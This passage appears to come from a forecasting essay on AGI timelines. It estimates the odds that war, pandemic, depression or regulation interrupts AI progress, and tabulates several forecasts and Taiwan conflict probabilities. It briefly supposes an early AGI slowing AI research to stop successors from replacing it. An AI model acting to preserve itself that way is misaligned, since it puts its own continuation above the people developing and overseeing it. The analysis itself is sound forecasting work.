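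The same researchers gave a much later date, 2116, for machines that could do every human occupation. AI Impacts asked that question without the condition, which Grace and colleagues mention as a possible cause of the 69-year gap, though they say they don't know what explains it. The respondents' fear of disruption can hardly explain the whole gap, because they would have to think it more likely than not that a disruption would delay automation by several decades. The respondents had also just answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

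### A forecast for 2043

In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on how likely AGI was by January 1, 2043. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, though he wrote in a personal capacity. To meet their high bar, AI would have to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than people cost.

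They multiplied the chances of ten events. Five were technical, such as inventing the algorithms and building cheap robots, and together came to about 1%. The other five were "derailments" that the world would have to avoid:

| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Their main reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | Governments would react to unrest over jobs and to threats to national security |
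| Delay caused by AI | 90% | An early AGI might warn people to slow down |
| War | 70% | China might attack Taiwan, or a rival might lash out at the country that was ahead |
| Pandemic | 90% | Natural outbreaks are becoming more frequent, and engineered ones easier to cause |
| Depression | 95% | Investors would stop paying for research and factories |

If all five chances are right, the chance of avoiding every derailment is

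0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 38%

which leaves a 62% chance that at least one would delay AGI past the deadline.

The war figure combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75% chance that such a war would cause a long enough delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started with lower odds, perhaps 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but raised them because a country about to lose its exports and military standing to a rival's AGI would have more reason to fight. They thought even a bloodless takeover of Taiwan would close its chip fabs, and quoted TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, who said the fabs depended on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

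For pandemics, they started from a study that implies a yearly chance of about 1% of an outbreak as bad as the 1918 influenza, or 18% over twenty years. They expected vaccines and luck to prevent most such outbreaks from delaying AGI, so they estimated a 5% chance of delay from a natural pandemic and added another 5% for an engineered one. They counted one true depression in two centuries of American history, which implies a 10% chance in twenty years, and guessed that half of all depressions would cause a delay. American patent applications fell by more than 40% during the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, although industrial research staff grew during the 1930s.

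All of these odds depend on the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would be in the final five years before the deadline, so a delay of only a few years would often mean missing it. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimate of the odds of derailment substantially.

An early AGI might slow AI research to keep its successors from replacing it. It would already be autonomous, because nobody gave it that aim, so this scenario doesn't belong in an estimate of interruptions before autonomy.

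### Is it fair to multiply the stages?

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, called the essay an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a middling chance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves recount how the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2015 by imagining six hurdles, each with even odds. But a candidate who had cleared five hurdles would probably have had much better than even odds at the sixth.

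They reply that they estimated each chance assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, which is the correct way to multiply probabilities. They also applied the method to 2100 and got 41%, so it doesn't always produce tiny numbers.

With the derailments, the fallacy would push the answer up, because every extra danger makes it less likely that the world avoids them all. If the five figures are separate guesses and the dangers tend to come together, as when a war causes a depression, the chance of at least one derailment could be as low as 30%, the size of the largest single risk. If the dangers never coincided, it would be 85%. The 62% estimate falls between these limits, but a war over Taiwan would probably cause a severe recession, so the true figure on these inputs is likely to be lower.

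The critics also attacked particular stages:

- A world that had expanded chip production enormously would depend less on Taiwan. The two called this a great criticism and conceded that today's concentration of factories might have influenced them too much.
- If the technology would be ready only just before 2043, little time would remain for anything to derail it. They answered that a derailment could strike at any time on the way there, while the world was otherwise on track.
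- Heavy regulation would also slow the technical steps, so a world in which those steps had succeeded was probably one with little regulation. The published exchange contains no direct answer to this.

 

Extreme events can speed AI up as well as slow it down. A critic suggested three that would speed it up: an international race, an early AGI that supplies key breakthroughs, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance would raise the estimated chance of AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to about 14%. The two forecasters accepted this as a reasonable change. Since then, there has been an investment boom and something close to an international race. A future shock could also slow AI and speed it up at the same time, for instance if a war destroyed chip factories and persuaded governments to pay for new ones.

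### What has changed since 2023

Some of the essay's technical assumptions are outdated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a single company might find it wildly difficult to raise $100 billion or $1 trillion for a speculative project, but Amazon now spends $100 billion on property and equipment in about four months.

They also doubted that AI would speed up its own development before it was cheap and fully general, because steam engines and computers had taken decades to show their effects. But METR found that AI seems to have caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports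 that agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. However, hours of agent work are a poor measure of progress, and OpenAI expects computing power to limit progress more as other obstacles shrink.

The essay's estimate of computing needs looks too high, at least for office work. It assumes that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, matching one person would take 100,000 to a million H100s. The estimate has a margin of error of four orders of magnitude either way. Today's models already do hours of specified software work on hardware that seems closer to the bottom of that range, but they can't yet replace a person across a whole job, so they don't refute the estimate.

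Their doubts about robots have held up better. The recent evidence on software doesn't show that machines can cheaply do most physical work. The essay may therefore still be a fair warning about AI that needs no human labour, but have little bearing on AI that can work alone at a computer.

Another entry in the same contest started with a 24.8% chance of AGI by 2043, a weighted average of four earlier forecasts, and adjusted it for 28 developments that could help or hinder progress. Its middle estimate was 13.9%, with a range of 7% to 21%. It gave a 20% chance to a large recession within twenty years and a 60% chance to taxes or sales restrictions on AI products. It gave the most weight to the obstacle of companies continuing to move work to countries with cheap labour instead of automating it. The 28 developments don't include war or pandemics. The reduction from 24.8% to 13.9% is mostly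 a judgement about technology and slow adoption, so it offers little support for the 62%.

### From a twenty-year forecast to a yearly risk

A forecast for 2043 has to be converted before it can be applied to other dates. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance of at least one interruption within T years is

P = 1 − exp(−h × T)

War, pandemic and depression come from outside the AI industry, and they are the derailments that depend most on the passage of time. The essay's chance of avoiding all three over twenty years is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. That gives

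h = −ln(0.60) / 20 = 2.6% a year

The chance of an interruption would be about 7% over three years and 46% over 24 years, so people disagree about it mostly because they disagree about how soon AI will become autonomous.

The 2.6% figure excludes shocks that would interrupt AI without delaying it past 2042. Counting every severe war, every pandemic on the scale of 1918 and every depression raises the rate to about 4.2% a year, which gives a 12% chance over three years and 64% over 24. If a company's pause of a few weeks also counts as an interruption, the chance is 100%, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both already paused.

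A constant rate is only an assumption, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the danger of war to grow as AGI approached, so the rate should rise towards the end of the period. If AGI is close, the next few years are the dangerous ones, and spreading the risk evenly over twenty years understates their risk.

Regulation fits the formula even less well. Governments would act because AI had become alarming, which depends on what it can do and not on how many years have passed. If the essay's 30% chance of derailment by regulation applied in full however soon AI arrived, the chance of an interruption within three years would be

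1 − 0.93 × 0.70 = 35%

If regulation instead followed a constant yearly rate, the figure would be 12%. A government with only three years to act is less likely to pass an effective law than one with twenty, so 35% is probably too high. But politicians were already discussing limits on AI in 2026, so 12% seems rather low for some kind of legal interruption, though a lasting one is much less likely.

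### How many years are left?

Forecasters define advanced AI differently, so their dates differ. The table counts from the end of 2026. Its last two columns apply the essay's figures at a constant rate, the first for the three outside shocks and the second for all five derailments.

| Forecast | What would exist | Years left | Outside shock first | Any of the five first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target, March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | 1.3 | 3% | 6% |
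| AI Futures Project's 2025 model, May 2031 | A system that develops software almost by itself | 4.4 | 11% | 19% |
| Metaculus, October 2032 | The first general AI system | 5.8 | 14% | 25% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2042 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply | 16 | 34% | 54% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2050 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 24 | 46% | 69% |

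The first row is a company's goal. Help Net Security notes that people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results. The other rows give either the date by which forecasters see a 50% chance or a model's typical date.

The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has changed its forecast dates a lot. According to 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the group pushed them back by about four years in December 2025, partly to allow for shortages of power and chips. The new model had AI far beyond human intelligence arriving in July 2034. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group shortened its forecasts again. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a commentary on that update, disagrees with the group, putting the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It also notes that a pause would lengthen all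 such forecasts.

In July 2026, the combined forecasts of users on the website Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The later date reflects a harder test, which includes holding a long conversation that experts can't tell from a person's and using a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median date for AGI's arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median panellist gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then. Without that condition, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving would be later than 2050.

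The AI Impacts date of 2042 comes from a December 2024 survey of researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of those invited replied, and that people at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The same researchers put the automation of all occupations at 2098. Over the 72 years to 2098, an annual rate of 2.6% would make an outside shock 84% likely, though it's hard to believe anyone can forecast the risk of war that far ahead.

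The recent record supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Things company leaders promised within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to OpenAI's target, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and late 2030, and the chance of an outside shock first would be 3% to 9%. This calculation applies Todd's finding to a much longer forecast than the ones it came from.

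Naam argues for later dates. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He and Todd may both be right, since Todd compared forecasts with progress in general and Naam looked at reliable work inside companies. Reliability matters more for an AI that works alone for long periods.

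A single date also hides how uncertain people are. The author of *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Using only the middle date, eight years away, the chance of an outside shock first is 19%. But suppose the four equally likely periods correspond to waits of 1, 4, 13 and 35 years. The average chance is then

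(2.5% + 9.8% + 28% + 59%) / 4 = 25%

More than half of that comes from the quarter of cases in which AI arrives after 2045, so an interruption is most likely if AI turns out to be hard to build.

None of these forecasts covers when AI will have lasting aims of its own. The first two rows of the table come closest to AI that works for long periods unsupervised. One to eight years seems a reasonable estimate for when such AI will arrive, which would make the chance of an outside shock before then roughly 3% to 19%. AI that can do without human labour is further off than most of these dates, since several of the definitions leave out physical work.

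### Taiwan and great-power war

War contributes more to the 2.6% than pandemics and depressions combined, so the result depends heavily on forecasts of war. The forecasts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected date from 2021 to 2023, before this year's summits between Trump and Xi and the war in the Gulf. The deadlines for several have since passed, so they can be checked against what happened.

In July 2021, the median forecast from six superforecasters was a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan killing at least 100 people within five years. No such conflict occurred in that time. In May 2023, Metaculus users gave a 5% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2025 and an 11% chance of a blockade, and neither happened. These events were all forecast to be unlikely, so their absence does little to show whether the forecasts were too high.

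The longer forecasts are more informative. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Given that none happened by 2025, these figures imply the following yearly risks:

| Period | Yearly chance of an invasion | Yearly chance of a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 3.4% | 3.3% |

So these forecasters expected the danger to be greatest in the late 2020s, when some people now expect AI to automate its own research. At 5.8% a year, the chance of an invasion within three years would be 16%, more than double the 7% for all outside shocks together. The superforecasters gave a 14% chance over five years to a much smaller conflict than an invasion, which implies about 3% a year, or 9% over three years. Both forecasts are years old, and one made today could be much higher or lower.

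Forecasts of wider wars vary more. In October 2022, Metaculus users gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043, and in May 2023 they gave a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put little trust in these forecasts because the forecasters had no money at stake. They preferred the median forecast of about thirty superforecasters and specialists, a 2% chance of a nuclear war killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, but treated it as a minimum. They settled on a 10% chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043 and a 70% chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2042. Together, these give a 7% chance of a war that causes such a delay, or only about 0.4% a year, so most of their risk of war comes from Taiwan.

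Alarm can badly distort short-term forecasts. In October 2022, when Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a 17% chance of imminent global nuclear war. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 1.6% chance of nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine within a year. They had the same evidence, but their estimates for these similar, though not identical, events were about ten times apart.

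A war over Taiwan would also do less to stop AI if it came late. If it began a year before AI was due to reach the threshold, developers might still reach it with the chips they already had. This is another reason not to count every shock within T years as a delay.

### The chance that nobody ever resumes

The chance of a permanent end follows from the chance of an interruption:

chance of a permanent end = chance of an interruption × chance that it is never reversed

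Most wars, pandemics and depressions in this estimate would leave universities, research papers and working factories somewhere. The second probability therefore depends on how many interruptions are true catastrophes and how often people would fail to recover from them.

A low estimate uses the superforecasters' 0.12% yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is about 5% of the total 2.6% yearly risk of interruption. If humanity never recovered from 3% of such catastrophes, about 0.14% of interruptions would be permanent. A high estimate uses the experts' yearly risk of 0.29%, about 11% of the total, and Rodriguez's harshest case, in which humanity fails to recover 68% of the time. About 8% of interruptions would then be permanent.

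| Years until AI is autonomous | Chance of an outside shock first | Permanent end, low | Permanent end, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 19% | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| 24 | 46% | 0.06% | 3.5% |

The high column uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It counts every catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity as a complete collapse, and it includes disasters caused by AI, some of which would happen after AI had become autonomous. Human extinction would also end AI development, but the superforecasters thought it about a ninth as likely as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so counting it would keep the total within the range.

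These figures leave out a permanent ban. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10% chance that regulation would still be delaying transformative AGI in 2100. Their figures for all five derailments imply a 28% chance that at least one would have prevented it by then. But their definition would count AI that arrived in 2101 as derailed, whereas a permanent ban would have to hold for as long as people could build AI.
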